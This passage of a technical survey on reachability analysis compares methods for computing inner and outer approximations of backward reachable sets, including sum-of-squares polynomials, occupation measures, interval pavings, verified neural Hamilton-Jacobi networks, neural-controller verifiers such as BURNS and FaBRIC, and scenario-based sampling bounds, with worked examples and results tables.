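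A cell with a positive lower bound lies inside the backward set, and a cell whose upper bound is at most zero lies outside it. The algorithm splits the remaining cells and starts again. The upper bound requires a finite set of controls, or an extra allowance for the controls between those tested. Tabbara and colleagues applied the method to five systems with up to five state variables.

### Polynomials that stay above the value

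Any function ψ that is never below V gives an inner approximation, even if it isn't close to V, because every state with ψ ≤ 0 also has V ≤ 0. *Inner-Approximating Reachable Sets for Polynomial Systems with Time-Varying Uncertainties* (Xue, Fränzle and Zhan, 2018) searches for such a function among polynomials. Its systems have a disturbance but no control. The backward set contains the states from which, under every disturbance, the system respects the state constraints until time T and is in the target at time T.

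If the constraints are gᵢ(x, t) ≤ 0 and the target is the set where every lⱼ(x) ≤ 0, the polynomial has to satisfy three inequalities:

- ∂ψ/∂t + ∇ψ·f(x, d) ≤ 0 for every permitted d,
- ψ(x, t) ≥ gᵢ(x, t) for every i,
- ψ(x, T) ≥ lⱼ(x) for every j.

The first inequality implies that ψ never increases along a trajectory, so if ψ is at most zero at the start, it stays at most zero. The second inequality then implies that the trajectory satisfies the constraints, and the third implies that it is in the target at time T. The states with ψ(x, 0) ≤ 0 therefore form an inner approximation. The inequalities only have to hold within a ball that surrounds the permitted states, because a trajectory would violate a constraint before it left the ball.

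Take x′ = d with d between −0.1 and 0.1, and require the state to stay in [−1, 1] for one unit of time. The true backward set is [−0.9, 0.9]. On the ball |x| ≤ 1.1, the polynomial

ψ(x, t) = x² − 1 + 0.22(1 − t)

satisfies the second and third inequalities. The first requires 0.22 − 2xd to be non-negative, and the following identity proves it:

0.22 − 2xd = (x/√11 − √11·d)² + (1.21 − x²)/11 + 11(0.01 − d²).

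The first term is a square, and the other two are non-negative for the permitted x and d. Setting ψ(x, 0) ≤ 0 gives x² ≤ 0.78, so the inner approximation is about [−0.883, 0.883]. With a ball of radius 2, the constant 0.22 must rise to 0.4, and the inner approximation shrinks to about [−0.775, 0.775]. In one of their examples, Xue and colleagues also found that a tighter ball gave a larger inner set.

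A computer can find both the polynomial and the proof by requiring each inequality to have such an identity, built from sums of squares. The search becomes a semidefinite program, a convex optimisation problem whose unknowns include matrices that must have no negative eigenvalues. The program minimises the integral of ψ(x, 0) over the ball, which pushes ψ down towards V and tends to enlarge the inner set. Semidefinite solvers use floating-point arithmetic, so a strict proof must also show that the inequalities still hold despite rounding errors.

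Xue and colleagues prove that suitable solutions exist whose inner sets converge in volume to the interior of the backward set as the polynomial degree grows. The Hausdorff distance may shrink more slowly. A low degree may give no useful result. For one two-variable system, degree 4 produced no inner approximation with the larger of two balls. Xue and colleagues judge accuracy by comparison with grid solutions and simulations, so they have no certified bound on the gap. They leave a comparison with outer approximations, using the Hausdorff distance, to future work.

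### Occupation measures

Semidefinite programs for backward sets can also start from occupation measures. The occupation measure of a trajectory gives the time the trajectory spends in each region. For the trajectory of x′ = −x starting at 1, the interval from 0.5 to 1 has measure ln 2, or about 0.69.

For any smooth function v, the change in v along a trajectory equals the integral of ∇v·f over the trajectory's occupation measure. This equation is linear in the measure even if the system is nonlinear. In the example, v(x) = x changes by about −0.63 in one unit of time, which equals the integral of −x over the measure.

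To find a backward set, one distributes initial states with a density of at most 1, requires their trajectories to end in the target, and maximises the total amount of initial states, which then equals the volume of the backward set. A computer can check the equation for only finitely many functions v, usually polynomials up to some degree. Dropping the equation for all other v can only increase the maximum, so the method produces outer approximations.

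Korda, Henrion and Jones (2013) computed inner approximations for polynomial systems without uncertain inputs by enclosing the initial states whose trajectories miss the target or violate a constraint. Trajectories from all states outside this enclosure reach the target without violating a constraint, so these states form an inner approximation. The search for the enclosure has an equivalent dual problem, which is to find a polynomial satisfying inequalities much like those of Xue and colleagues.

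With a control, the outer approximation is still straightforward, because the distribution can include any trajectory that some control produces. The inner approximation is harder, because a state fails only if *every* control fails from that state.

### Pavings with doors

In *Bracketing backward reach sets of a dynamical system*, Le Mézo, Jaulin and Zerr compute inner and outer approximations from a paving, without polynomials or Lipschitz constants. They consider systems without inputs, x′ = f(x), and look for all states that reach the target, with no time limit. Their paving has *doors*, the parts of the boundaries between boxes through which a trajectory may pass. Interval arithmetic encloses all the velocities in a box, so the method doesn't need to solve the differential equation.

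For the inner approximation, all doors start open, and the algorithm removes only trajectories that must reach the target. It closes the doors of every box inside the target and then works backward along the flow. Suppose every velocity in a box points down and to the left. Once the left and bottom sides are closed, every trajectory in the box must cross a side that leads to the target. The algorithm then also closes the other two sides and adds the box to the inner approximation. It can stop at any time, because the open doors still allow every trajectory that never reaches the target.

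For the outer approximation, all doors start closed. The algorithm opens the doors of every box that touches the target, then repeatedly opens any part of a boundary from which a possible velocity leads to an open door. Here the algorithm must continue until nothing changes, because stopping early could leave out states that take a long route to the target.

If the result isn't accurate enough, the algorithm halves the undetermined boxes and repeats both computations. It can also use the doors to classify part of a box without splitting it, since a door may cover only part of a side.

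### Learned value functions with a proven error

A neural network can approximate V without storing a grid. DeepReach, which many later papers build on, trains a network to satisfy the Hamilton–Jacobi equation at randomly chosen states and times. But a small error in the equation at these points doesn't prove that the network is close to V.

Suppose x′ = u, and a player chooses u between −1 and 1 to maximize a final score that is zero everywhere. The true value function is V = 0, and the equation for V is ∂V/∂τ = |∂V/∂x|, where τ is the time remaining. The tent-shaped function max(τ − |x|, 0) satisfies the same equation everywhere except at its kinks, where random samples almost never fall. A smooth network that approximates the tent violates the equation near the top, but possibly only in a very narrow strip.

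Jang and Xiao (2026), in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*, study the case where a control has to avoid obstacles and there is no disturbance. They prove that a function that satisfies the equation almost everywhere, along with the correct condition at time zero, is never below the true value. Any such error therefore makes states look safer than they are.

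Solanki and colleagues check the equation at every state and time in a region, including any narrow strips. They translate the network and its derivatives into formulas and use a solver called dReal to search for a point where the error exceeds a limit. If the network differs from g by at most ε₁ when no time is left, and the two sides of the equation differ by at most ε₂ everywhere, then the network differs from V by at most

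ε = ε₁ + ε₂τ.

The second error grows by at most ε₂ per unit time along a trajectory. With ε₁ = 0.02, ε₂ = 0.04 and a horizon of 2, the total error is at most 0.02 + 2 × 0.04 = 0.1, the value used in the earlier example. The argument only covers states whose trajectories remain in the checked region, so that region has to extend beyond the set of interest.

The solver may report a false counterexample, but if it finds none, the error limit holds. When it finds one, the method retrains the network with extra samples near that point and checks again. Solanki and colleagues tested the method on a system with two variables, position and velocity, and a network with one hidden layer of 16 neurons.

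| Limit on the total error ε | Training (seconds) | Checking (seconds) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 837 | 1,367 | Certified |
| 0.27 | none | 22 | Counterexample |
| 0.27 | 181 | 2,735 | Certified |
| 0.243 | none | 5,537 | Certified |
| 0.2187 | none | 237 | Counterexample |

Further training didn't reach the last limit, so 0.243 was the best certified result. The checks took about 2.7 hours, compared with 17 minutes for the training runs in the table. The certified error is also large for this problem. The initial set is x₁² + x₂² ≤ 0.5, a disc of radius 0.71. Lowering or raising the 0.5 by 0.243 changes the radius to 0.51 or 0.86.

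Better counterexamples might reduce retraining. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) argues that a few scattered counterexamples correct a network only locally, and that a more systematic search can show the shape of the whole region where it fails.

### Training for errors on the safe side

When the disturbance seeks an unsafe target and the control avoids it, a safety filter can tolerate a value that is too low, because this error only marks some safe states as unsafe. *ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains a network towards a slightly different equation, which lowers the value by a margin that grows with the remaining time. The exact solution of this equation lies between V − ετ and V, so the set where it is at most zero contains the whole unsafe backward set. The complement of this set is an inner approximation of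 the safe states.

The trained network satisfies the new equation only approximately. If it violates the required inequality by at most δ anywhere, raising the threshold from zero to δT restores the guarantee for a horizon of T. However, Givens and colleagues can only estimate δ from samples. In their tests on systems with up to 13 variables, ConDR misclassified fewer unsafe states as safe than the two methods they compared it with.

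Jang and Xiao also train for one-sided errors and don't claim that the trained model satisfies the required inequalities everywhere. Their network produces several candidate lower bounds and takes the highest at each state, which gives a valid lower bound if all the candidates are valid.

Other recent methods give guarantees that hold with a stated probability, including those in *Contingency-Aware Planning via Certified Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Muenprasitivej and Aksaray, 2026) and *HJ-Gauss* (2026).

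### Dimension limits and costs

The table compares the methods by the inputs they allow and the number of state variables they can handle. For the grid solvers, this number is a practical limit given by Jang and Xiao. The number for Le Mézo and colleagues comes from the accompanying software, and the rest come from the published examples.

| Method | Inputs | Guaranteed approximation | State variables | Main cost |
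|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary grid solver | Control and disturbance | None | Up to 6 | Grid points |
| Tabbara and colleagues | Control, discrete time | Inner and outer | Up to 5 | Grid cells |
| Xue and colleagues | Disturbance, polynomial system | Inner | Up to 7 | Polynomial coefficients |
| Le Mézo and colleagues | None | Inner and outer | 2 | Boxes |
| Solanki and colleagues | Control and disturbance | Inner and outer | 2 | Checking the network |
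| Givens and colleagues | Control and disturbance | None for the trained network | Up to 13 | Training |

A grid with 100 points per axis and eight bytes per value takes up 8 megabytes in three dimensions and 8 terabytes in six. Pavings and adaptive grids save memory by refining only the undetermined cells, but the number of these cells also grows exponentially with the dimension.

At a fixed degree, the number of coefficients in a polynomial grows more slowly with dimension than the number of points in a grid. A polynomial of degree 4 in seven state variables and time has 495 coefficients, and one of degree 6 has 3,003. In Xue and colleagues' seven-variable example, raising the degree from 4 to 6 increased the running time from 57 seconds to 94 minutes. The grid solver they used for comparison ran out of memory with ten points per axis. That grid has ten million values, which occupy only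 about 80 megabytes, so the failure may be due more to that solver than to grids in general.

For their two systems with two variables, computing degree-10 polynomials took about 4 and 25 seconds, while the grid solver took 334 and 519 seconds. This speed advantage may no longer hold, since Jang and Xiao report that grid solvers can now handle three-dimensional problems in tens to hundreds of milliseconds. The polynomial result still has a guarantee that the ordinary grid solution lacks.

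## Systems with neural network controllers

A neural network controller takes the state x and returns a control value N(x). Once the network is fixed, it determines the control, and a discrete-time system becomes xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, N(xₖ)), possibly with a disturbance. The system's backward reachable set contains the states that this network brings into the target, though a better controller might reach the target from more states.

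### Folded sets, many pieces and lost connections

The system xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + N(xₖ), where the network N(x) = −2·max(x, 0) has a single ReLU unit, leaves negative states where they are and moves every positive state x to −x. One step maps [−1, 1] onto [−1, 0] and has no inverse, because 0.5 and −0.5 both end at −0.5. The same happens in continuous time if x′ = u and the network updates u only once per unit of time. The boundary argument therefore does not apply in either case.

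The states that reach [−0.5, −0.2] in one step form two separate intervals, [−0.5, −0.2] and [0.2, 0.5]. In classical systems, a change of variables turns backward analysis into forward analysis. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021) explains that a network's nonlinearities and matrix dimensions prevent this, and *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) adds that the weight matrices generally have no inverse. A ReLU network is linear for each combination of active and inactive neurons, so one could in principle treat every combination separately, but 30 neurons have more than a billion combinations. Far fewer can occur when the network has few inputs, but their number grows quickly with the inputs and neurons.

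In forward analysis, many verifiers use one tool for the network and another for the rest of the system, and passing sets between them can lose the connection between x and N(x). Suppose the next state is x + N(x) and N(x) = −x/2, so that the state halves at every step. If the analysis keeps only the ranges [−1, 1] for x and [−0.5, 0.5] for N(x), it has to allow every sum between −1.5 and 1.5. After five such steps, the true range is about [−0.03, 0.03] and the computed one about [−7.6, 7.6]. According to *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems* (2021), losses like this in every control cycle quickly make the result useless. The paper presents a more precise way to chain Taylor models and zonotopes.

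### Inner and outer ranges with RINO

In *RINO*, Goubault and Putot (2022) use the same affine forms for the network and the rest of the system, which preserves much of this connection. They then apply their mean-value method to the whole loop, so RINO must also differentiate the network. This is easy for smooth activation functions such as tanh, whose derivative is 1 − tanh². RINO doesn't support ReLU, which has no derivative at zero.

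At the time, Goubault and Putot knew of no other tool that computed inner approximations for systems with neural network controllers. The table gives width ratios calculated from their published ranges at the final time.

| System | Variables | Width ratio for each variable |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain car, discrete time | 2 | 0.51, 0.50 |
| TORA, a cart with an actuator | 4 | 0.49, 0.70, empty, empty |
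| ACC, a car following another | 6 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00, 0.74, empty, empty |
| B1, sigmoid network | 2 | 0.25, empty |
| B3, tanh network | 2 | 0.31, empty |
| B4, tanh network | 3 | empty, 0.57, empty |

The three perfect ratios for ACC are for variables of the car in front, which the network doesn't control. In four other tests, RINO found no inner range for any variable. Controllers that bring trajectories together probably make such failures more likely, as happens in other systems that settle quickly.

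Shorter time steps can make both bounds less accurate. When Goubault and Putot reduced the step for B1 from 0.05 to 0.01, the outer range of the first variable became 1.8 times as wide and the inner range disappeared. They explain that shorter steps improve the Taylor expansion but require the program to approximate sets more often.

An inner range for even one variable can show that a system can break a safety rule. In B1, a hypothetical rule requires the first variable to stay below 1. The inner approximation, like the outer one, exceeds 1 at some times, so the system can break the rule. RINO was about 9 to 500 times faster than Verisig 2.0 and ReachNN*, which compute only outer approximations, in the tests those tools completed. Its outer ranges were about as tight as Verisig's.

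### Preimages of the network alone

Inner approximations of backward reachable sets can be computed using only outer approximations of forward reachable sets. If the outer approximation computed from a set of initial states lies inside the target, every state in that set reaches the target. Existing network verifiers can supply the outer approximation, so the remaining task is to find a large set that passes this test.

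*PREMAP* (2024) approximates the preimage of a network, the set of inputs whose outputs meet a given condition. It replaces the network with linear bounds, splits the inputs into smaller regions, and tightens the bounds in each. Users can stop it at any time and keep the approximation found so far.

For example, suppose the output 0.3 − max(x, 0) must be non-negative, with x between −1 and 1. The true preimage is [−1, 0.3]. For x between −1 and 1, max(x, 0) is at most (x + 1)/2, so the output is non-negative if (x + 1)/2 ≤ 0.3. This gives the inner approximation [−1, −0.4]. For the outer approximation, max(x, 0) is at least αx for any slope α between 0 and 1. A slope of 0.5 gives [−1, 0.6] and a slope of 1 gives [−1, 0.3], so optimising the slope can tighten the approximation. Splitting the range at zero makes max(x, 0) linear on each half, so both approximations become exact. Larger networks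 usually need many splits.

*Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025) improves the choice of splits and extends the method to convolutional networks. It computes both inner and outer approximations. But the preimage of a controller alone isn't enough to determine which states reach a goal, because the next state depends on x as well as N(x).

### Growing balls around successful states

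*BURNS* (Sidrane and Tumova, 2026) analyzes the controller together with the rest of the system. Sidrane and Tumova pick a state, simulate k steps, and keep the state if its trajectory ends in the goal. They then look for the nearest state whose trajectory misses the goal. All closer states reach the goal, so they form a ball around the chosen state that lies inside the k-step backward reachable set. The union of many such balls is an inner approximation, and it can approximate a set that is curved or has several pieces.

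A mixed-integer linear program, which has linear constraints and some variables restricted to whole numbers, performs the search. For a ReLU unit with input x between l < 0 and u > 0 and output t, the constraints are

t ≥ 0, t ≥ x, t ≤ uδ and t ≤ x − l(1 − δ), where δ is 0 or 1.

The constraints force t = x when δ = 1 and t = 0 when δ = 0, so the program represents the network exactly. Piecewise-linear upper and lower bounds replace the other nonlinear functions. These bounds allow some trajectories that the real system can't follow, which can only bring the nearest miss closer and shrink the ball.

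Suppose the system halves the state at each step and the goal is [0, 3], so the true one-step backward set is [0, 6]. The nearest states to 2 that miss the goal lie just below 0, so the ball around 2 has radius 2 and covers [0, 4]. If the bounds allow an error of 0.1 in either direction, states below 0.2 might miss the goal, and the ball shrinks to [0.2, 3.8]. A ball around 5 covers [4.2, 5.8], and a ball around 4 fills the gap between these two.

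The preprint *BURNS* (2025) tests the method on a robot moving in the plane. A network with three layers of ten neurons sets the robot's heading, and the goal region is a rectangle. The table shows the balls' coverage of the true backward sets, estimated from 10,000 random points per step.

| Balls per step | One step back | Seven steps back | All steps together | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
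| 5 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.59 | 3.1 |
| 15 | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.88 | 8.5 |
| 25 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 13.2 |

With 15 or 25 balls per step, the method proved in under 0.1 seconds that one proposed starting region lies entirely within the balls, so the robot reaches the goal from anywhere in that region. The balls never fully covered a second region, but that alone doesn't prove that the robot can miss the goal from there. The seventh step took more than half of the total time because the program contains a separate copy of the network and the system for each step, which limits how far back the method can go.

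In *Goal-Reaching Control Synthesis for Neural Network Control Systems via Backward Reachability*, Zhang, Winn and colleagues (2025) describe all input-output pairs of a ReLU network as a finite union of constrained zonotopes, and use this union to compute inner approximations of backward reachable sets for nonlinear systems.

### FaBRIC's outer boxes

Sampling the whole state space is impractical when the backward set occupies only a tiny part of it. In *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande and colleagues therefore first compute an outer box, then search within it for an inner set. *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) had outlined this idea shortly before.

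Mixed-integer programs compute the outer box by finding the smallest and largest value of each coordinate among the states that may reach the target. The piecewise-linear bounds on the nonlinear functions are loose over a large region, so the first box is usually too big. The algorithm, called DRiPy, computes new bounds that only have to hold in this box, solves the programs again, and repeats until the box's volume barely shrinks.

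Suppose an analysis looks for the starting points in [−3, 3] that the earlier function x + 0.1x² maps into the target [−1, 1], and encloses the term 0.1x² in an interval. The term initially lies between 0 and 0.9, which gives the outer box [−1.9, 1]. Within this box the term is at most 0.361, so the next box is [−1.361, 1]. After five rounds the box is [−1.13, 1], while the true set is about [−1.127, 0.916]. Further rounds can't lower the upper end, because the box still contains x = 0, where the term is zero.

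Akinwande and colleagues tested their algorithms on three systems: TORA, a car model called Unicycle, and Attitude, which describes the orientation of an aircraft. Each system had a small, a medium and a large ReLU network. For five steps of Unicycle with the small network, the older method HyBReach-MILP took 5,501 seconds to compute an outer box of volume 1,840. DRiPy computed a box of volume 151 in 61 seconds without refinement, and one of volume 40 in 1,898 seconds with refinement. HyBReach-MILP often hit the time limit, which partly explains its loose results. On Attitude, its box filled 63% of the domain, compared with 0.02% for DRiPy's refined box.

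### Inner candidates and a forward check

A forward check tests each inner candidate by computing an outer approximation of all the states it leads to under every permitted disturbance. If this approximation lies inside the goal, the candidate belongs to the must-reach set. Akinwande and colleagues propose three ways to find candidates.

- SHARP shrinks the outer box towards its centre, with a separate factor for each coordinate, until it passes the check.
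- CRISP samples states in the outer box, keeps those that reach the goal, and finds the largest box inside their convex hull.
- CLEAN uses the samples that fail instead, and finds the largest box that contains none of them.

In the one-variable example, SHARP must keep the centre of [−1.13, 1], so moving the upper end down to 0.916 also moves the lower end up to −1.046. CRISP can move the centre and get close to the true set with enough samples. If the backward set is a ring, CRISP's convex hull fills the hole, and the forward check rejects a box placed there. CLEAN can avoid the hole, but it needs integer variables for every failed sample, which makes its program harder to solve. When a candidate from CRISP or CLEAN fails the check, the algorithm searches again inside that candidate.

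The table shows the volumes of the inner sets and the running times for five steps with the small networks.

| System | Variables | BURNS | SHARP | CRISP | CLEAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 4 | 0.000635 (33 s) | 0.0000185 (7 s) | 0.000382 (9 s) | 0.0000024 (7 s) |
| Unicycle | 4 | none (606 s) | 0.0059 (158 s) | 0.0194 (137 s) | 0.0167 (50 s) |
| Attitude | 6 | none (558 s) | 0.00013 (18,041 s) | 0.00069 (5,297 s) | 0.00041 (13,828 s) |

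BURNS found the largest set on TORA, with 1.7 times the volume of CRISP's box. Because TORA has four dimensions, the set is only about 14% wider in each, on average. On the other two systems, BURNS returned no usable set, while CRISP succeeded with all the networks. Attitude shows why sampling the whole domain fails. If 50 million points were drawn uniformly from its domain, the chance that even one would land in CRISP's certified box is about 6%. The true backward set is larger than this box, but evidently still hard to find by sampling.

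The comparison may understate what BURNS can do. Akinwande and colleagues reimplemented it and reported the best result of ten attempts. If each attempt produced a single ball, the union of all ten could have covered more. On Attitude, they also had to use coarser bounds for BURNS to keep it from timing out. However, they checked their own candidates with a separate forward analysis, but relied on BURNS's construction to guarantee its results.

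These inner results describe the states that must reach the goal, while the outer results describe the states that may reach the unsafe set, so the ratio of their volumes doesn't measure the gap between inner and outer bounds. For TORA with the small network, CRISP's box has a volume of 0.000382 and DRiPy's refined box has a volume of 0.0416, but their ratio, 0.9%, doesn't measure the accuracy of either. Without a disturbance, running DRiPy on the goal would give an outer box that matches CRISP's inner box.

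### Meeting in the middle

FaBRIC combines the backward sets with forward analysis. To prove that a system reaches its goal in 50 steps, FaBRIC can compute an outer approximation of the states reachable after 47 steps and check that this set lies inside an inner approximation of the states that reach the goal in the last three. To prove safety, it checks that the forward sets avoid the unsafe states and that the last forward set avoids the outer approximations of the backward sets. The table compares running times in seconds.

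| System and network | Forward analysis alone | FaBRIC, reaching the goal | FaBRIC, avoiding unsafe states |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORA, small | 2 | 11 | 6 |
| Unicycle, small | 1,303 | 281 | 292 |
| Unicycle, large | 2,928 | 385 | 409 |
| Attitude, small | 6,980 | 8,365 | 4,001 |

FaBRIC was more than seven times faster than forward analysis on Unicycle with the large network, but several times slower on TORA. A single forward analysis can check both properties, while FaBRIC needs a separate run for each. With both runs counted, FaBRIC was only 2.2 to 3.7 times faster on Unicycle and took about twice as long on Attitude.

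### Comparing a verifier with a value function

*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) uses a value function to study how conservative a set-based verifier is. Its method, RoVer-CoRe, deals with controllers that receive an inaccurate estimate of the state, such as one derived from camera images. Since the controller is fixed, the only inputs left to optimize in the Hamilton-Jacobi game are the estimation error and the disturbance, both chosen to make the system fail.

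At each state, the Hamilton–Jacobi equation requires the worst control value that a permitted error can cause. For a simple controller, Lin and colleagues can compute this value exactly. For a network, they use an existing verifier to enclose all possible outputs in an interval, then allow any control in that interval. This can only enlarge the computed set of unsafe states.

They compared RoVer-CoRe with NNV 2.0, a widely used verifier that propagates sets, on a rover that moves at 1 metre per second towards a round obstacle with a radius of 1 metre. The controller was a ReLU network with two layers of 128 neurons, and its position estimate could be wrong by half a metre along each axis. The table gives the volume of the states from which the rover may hit the obstacle within a given time. The last column leaves out the obstacle, which both sets contain.

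| Seconds | RoVer-CoRe (m²·rad) | NNV 2.0 (m²·rad) | Ratio | Ratio without the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 27.4 | 50.9 | 1.86 | 4.1 |
| 1.0 | 39.9 | 94.9 | 2.38 | 3.7 |
| 1.5 | 58.1 | 162.2 | 2.79 | 3.7 |
| 2.0 | 82.8 | 260.9 | 3.15 | 3.8 |
| 2.5 | 115.3 | 365.3 | 3.17 | 3.6 |

Lin and colleagues attribute the growing ratio to the wrapping effect. But the obstacle accounts for about 20 m²·rad of each volume, which pulls the early ratios towards 1. When this part is subtracted, the ratio stays roughly constant, so the growth alone is weak evidence that errors build up from step to step. A more precise setting of NNV lowered the ratio at one second from 2.38 to 2.04, but was impractical for longer times.

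These ratios give only a one-sided bound, because RoVer-CoRe's set is also meant to contain the true set. If it does, the true set is no larger than 115.3 at 2.5 seconds, and NNV's set is at least 3.17 times as large as the true set. An inner approximation would give an upper bound on this factor. The lower bound is itself an estimate, since RoVer-CoRe uses an ordinary grid solver with no proven bound on its numerical error.

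Lin and colleagues also compared their method with simulation, using a rover controller simple enough that they could compute the worst control exactly. From each state on the grid, they simulated 10,000 trajectories with random estimation errors. The simulations missed many of the unsafe states that RoVer-CoRe found, although the simulation results had stabilised after the first 1,000 trajectories.

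## Estimates from simulation with probabilistic guarantees

In the rover test, 10,000 random simulations from each state still missed many unsafe states. But simulation requires only a program or machine that one can run, and statistical methods can bound the probability that a new random trajectory ends outside an estimated set.

Each simulated end point is reachable, apart from numerical integration error, but the states between the end points may not be. The convex hull of the end points is guaranteed to be an inner approximation only if the reachable set R is convex.

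### Testing a fixed set on new samples

To estimate how often a system ends outside a candidate set S, we choose a probability distribution for the initial states and inputs, simulate M independent trajectories, and count those that end outside S. If a random trajectory ends outside S with probability p, all M trajectories end inside it with probability (1 − p)ᴹ. For M = 1,000 and p = 0.69%, this is about 0.001. So if all 1,000 trajectories end inside S, we can conclude with 99.9% confidence that p is at most about 0.7%.

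The confidence refers to the random draw of samples. A set whose failure probability exceeds the bound has less than a 0.1% chance of passing the test. For a confidence of 1 − δ, the bound after M successes is at most ln(1/δ)/M. Taking ten times as many samples makes this limit ten times smaller, while reducing δ from 0.001 to one in a billion only triples it.

If k of the M trajectories fail, the bound is the largest p for which

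Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ (M choose i) pⁱ(1 − p)ᴹ⁻ⁱ ≥ δ.

The left-hand side is the probability of at most k failures. With five failures in 1,000, the bound rises to about 1.6%.

The test samples must be separate from those used to fit the set, because a fitted set naturally contains the samples it was fitted to. In *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method*, Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues (2025) divided 3,000 simulated end points between fitting a set and testing it. For the Duffing oscillator, a two-variable system that can behave chaotically, an even split gave a bound of 1.8% with δ = 10⁻⁹ in 10 to 15 seconds. An older method, which fitted the set to every point and then refitted it without each point in turn, took 22 minutes and gave a bound of 3.5%. Very uneven splits gave much weaker bounds, 78% with only ten points for fitting and 87% with only ten for testing.

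### Fitting a set to the samples

The scenario approach provides a guarantee without separate test samples. It finds the smallest set of a chosen shape that contains N independent samples, and corrects for the number d of parameters that the fit can adjust. If the fitting problem is convex, a new sample falls outside the set with probability at most ε, with confidence 1 − δ, provided that

Σᵢ₌₀ᵈ⁻¹ (N choose i) εⁱ(1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ δ.

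This is the same sum as for a fixed set with d − 1 failures, so each additional parameter has the same effect on the bound as one additional failure. The table gives the bounds for 1,000 samples and δ = 0.001.

| Use of the 1,000 samples | Parameters fitted | Bound on the failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Test a fixed set, no failures | 0 | 0.69% |
| Fit an interval in one dimension | 2 | 0.92% |
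| Fit an axis-aligned box in six dimensions | 12 | 2.5% |
| Fit an ellipsoid in six dimensions | 27 | 4.5% |

A few unusual samples can make the fitted set much larger. Campi and Garatti proved that the user may discard k samples to shrink the set if the sum, with its upper limit changed to k + d − 1, is still at most δ after being multiplied by (k + d − 1 choose k).

Devonport and Arcak (2020), in *Estimating Reachable Sets with Scenario Optimization*, apply the approach to ellipsoids and related shapes. They use a simpler condition that is sufficient but not necessary:

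N ≥ (1/ε)·(e/(e − 1))·(ln(1/δ) + d), where e ≈ 2.718.

An ellipsoid in n dimensions has n(n + 1)/2 parameters for its shape and n for its centre, so the number of samples needed grows like n². If its axes are parallel to the coordinate axes, it has only 2n parameters, and the number of samples grows like n. The number of disturbances doesn't affect how many samples are needed.

Devonport and Arcak tested the method on a powered leg brace that helps its user stand up. The model has six state variables and 12 parameters that depend on the user's weight, which can vary by 5%. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 10⁻⁹, the condition requires 1,510 samples for a general ellipsoid and 1,036 for an axis-aligned one. The exact sum would require about 1,390 for the general ellipsoid. Simulating the samples took around an hour, and fitting the ellipsoids took less than half a minute. They then tested the ellipsoids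 for three time points on 46,052 new samples. The ellipsoids contained between 99.3% and 99.8% of them, above the guaranteed 95%.

### Coverage and containment

Coverage is the probability that a set contains the next sample. High coverage doesn't guarantee that the set lies inside the reachable set or contains it. The whole state space has perfect coverage, however small the reachable set is, so coverage doesn't limit how many unreachable states a set includes. A set with high coverage can also leave out much of the reachable set. Devonport and Arcak point out that their estimates are generally neither inner nor outer approximations.

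Suppose a system starts at 0 and adds a disturbance between −1 and 1 at each of 20 steps. Its reachable set is [−20, 20]. If we draw each disturbance uniformly at random, the disturbances mostly cancel out, and 1,000 end points typically span only about [−8, 8]. The candidate set [−10, 10] has a 94% chance of passing a test with 1,000 new samples, because about 6 in 100,000 random trajectories end outside it. Yet it leaves out half of the reachable set, and an adversary who chooses every disturbance can always push the state to 20.

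Rare failures can also occupy a wide region. In six dimensions, a ball with 44% of the radius of the initial ball has about 0.7% of its volume. A system that fails from every starting point in the smaller ball would therefore have roughly a one in a thousand chance of passing the 1,000-sample test. Dietrich and colleagues use such balls to show that turning coverage into certain containment requires a number of samples that grows exponentially with the dimension, if the only other information is a limit on how fast the tested function can change.

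Liu, Tabbara and colleagues prove a similar result for estimating the reachable set in Hausdorff distance in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026). Suppose the distance between two trajectories can at most double by the final time, and the estimate may be off by at most a tenth of the initial set's radius. In six dimensions, any method that uses fewer than about 3.1 million independent end points fails on some such system with a probability above 0.1%. In twelve dimensions, the threshold is about 3.1 trillion. These are worst cases, and an easy system may need far fewer samples. A six-dimensional ellipsoid can achieve 95% coverage with only 1,390 samples because coverage allows it to miss places that random trajectories rarely visit.

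Coverage also depends on the sampling distribution. If the real disturbances tend to push in one direction, a test with independent disturbances may greatly underestimate the failure probability. Pantazis and Chong (2026), in *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees*, make the scenario approach less sensitive to differences between the sampled and real distributions. They fit a set for each time step, and count a failure if a trajectory leaves its set at any step. To allow for errors in the data, they fit the sets to all trajectories within a distance r of each sampled one. By adjusting a penalty, the user can choose smaller sets with more failures, or larger sets with fewer. With confidence 1 − δ, the method gives lower and upper bounds on the failure probability, even if an adversary can move each random trajectory by up to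 r.

The margin also helps if the real trajectories follow a slightly different distribution from the sampled ones. If moving trajectories by an average of r/100 turns the sampled distribution into the real one, at most 1% of them move by more than r, so the failure probability rises by at most one percentage point. The guarantee still doesn't cover an adversary who can choose the rarest start and disturbance every time.

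### Convex hulls and padding

Every simulated end point belongs to the reachable set R, so the convex hull of the end points lies inside the convex hull of R. Lew and Pavone (2020), in *Sampling-based Reachability Analysis*, treat the sampled hull as a random set and prove that it converges to the hull of R as the number of samples grows. They also propose adversarial sampling, which uses the end points found so far to search for starts and inputs that would extend the hull.

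Lew, Janson and colleagues (2021) enlarge the sampled hull by a distance ε on every side in *A Simple and Efficient Sampling-based Algorithm for General Reachability Analysis*. To prove that the enlarged hull contains R, they need a Lipschitz constant L, so that initial states a distance r apart end at most Lr apart. They also need the boundary of R to come from the boundary of the initial set, as it does for a differential equation with a single flow.

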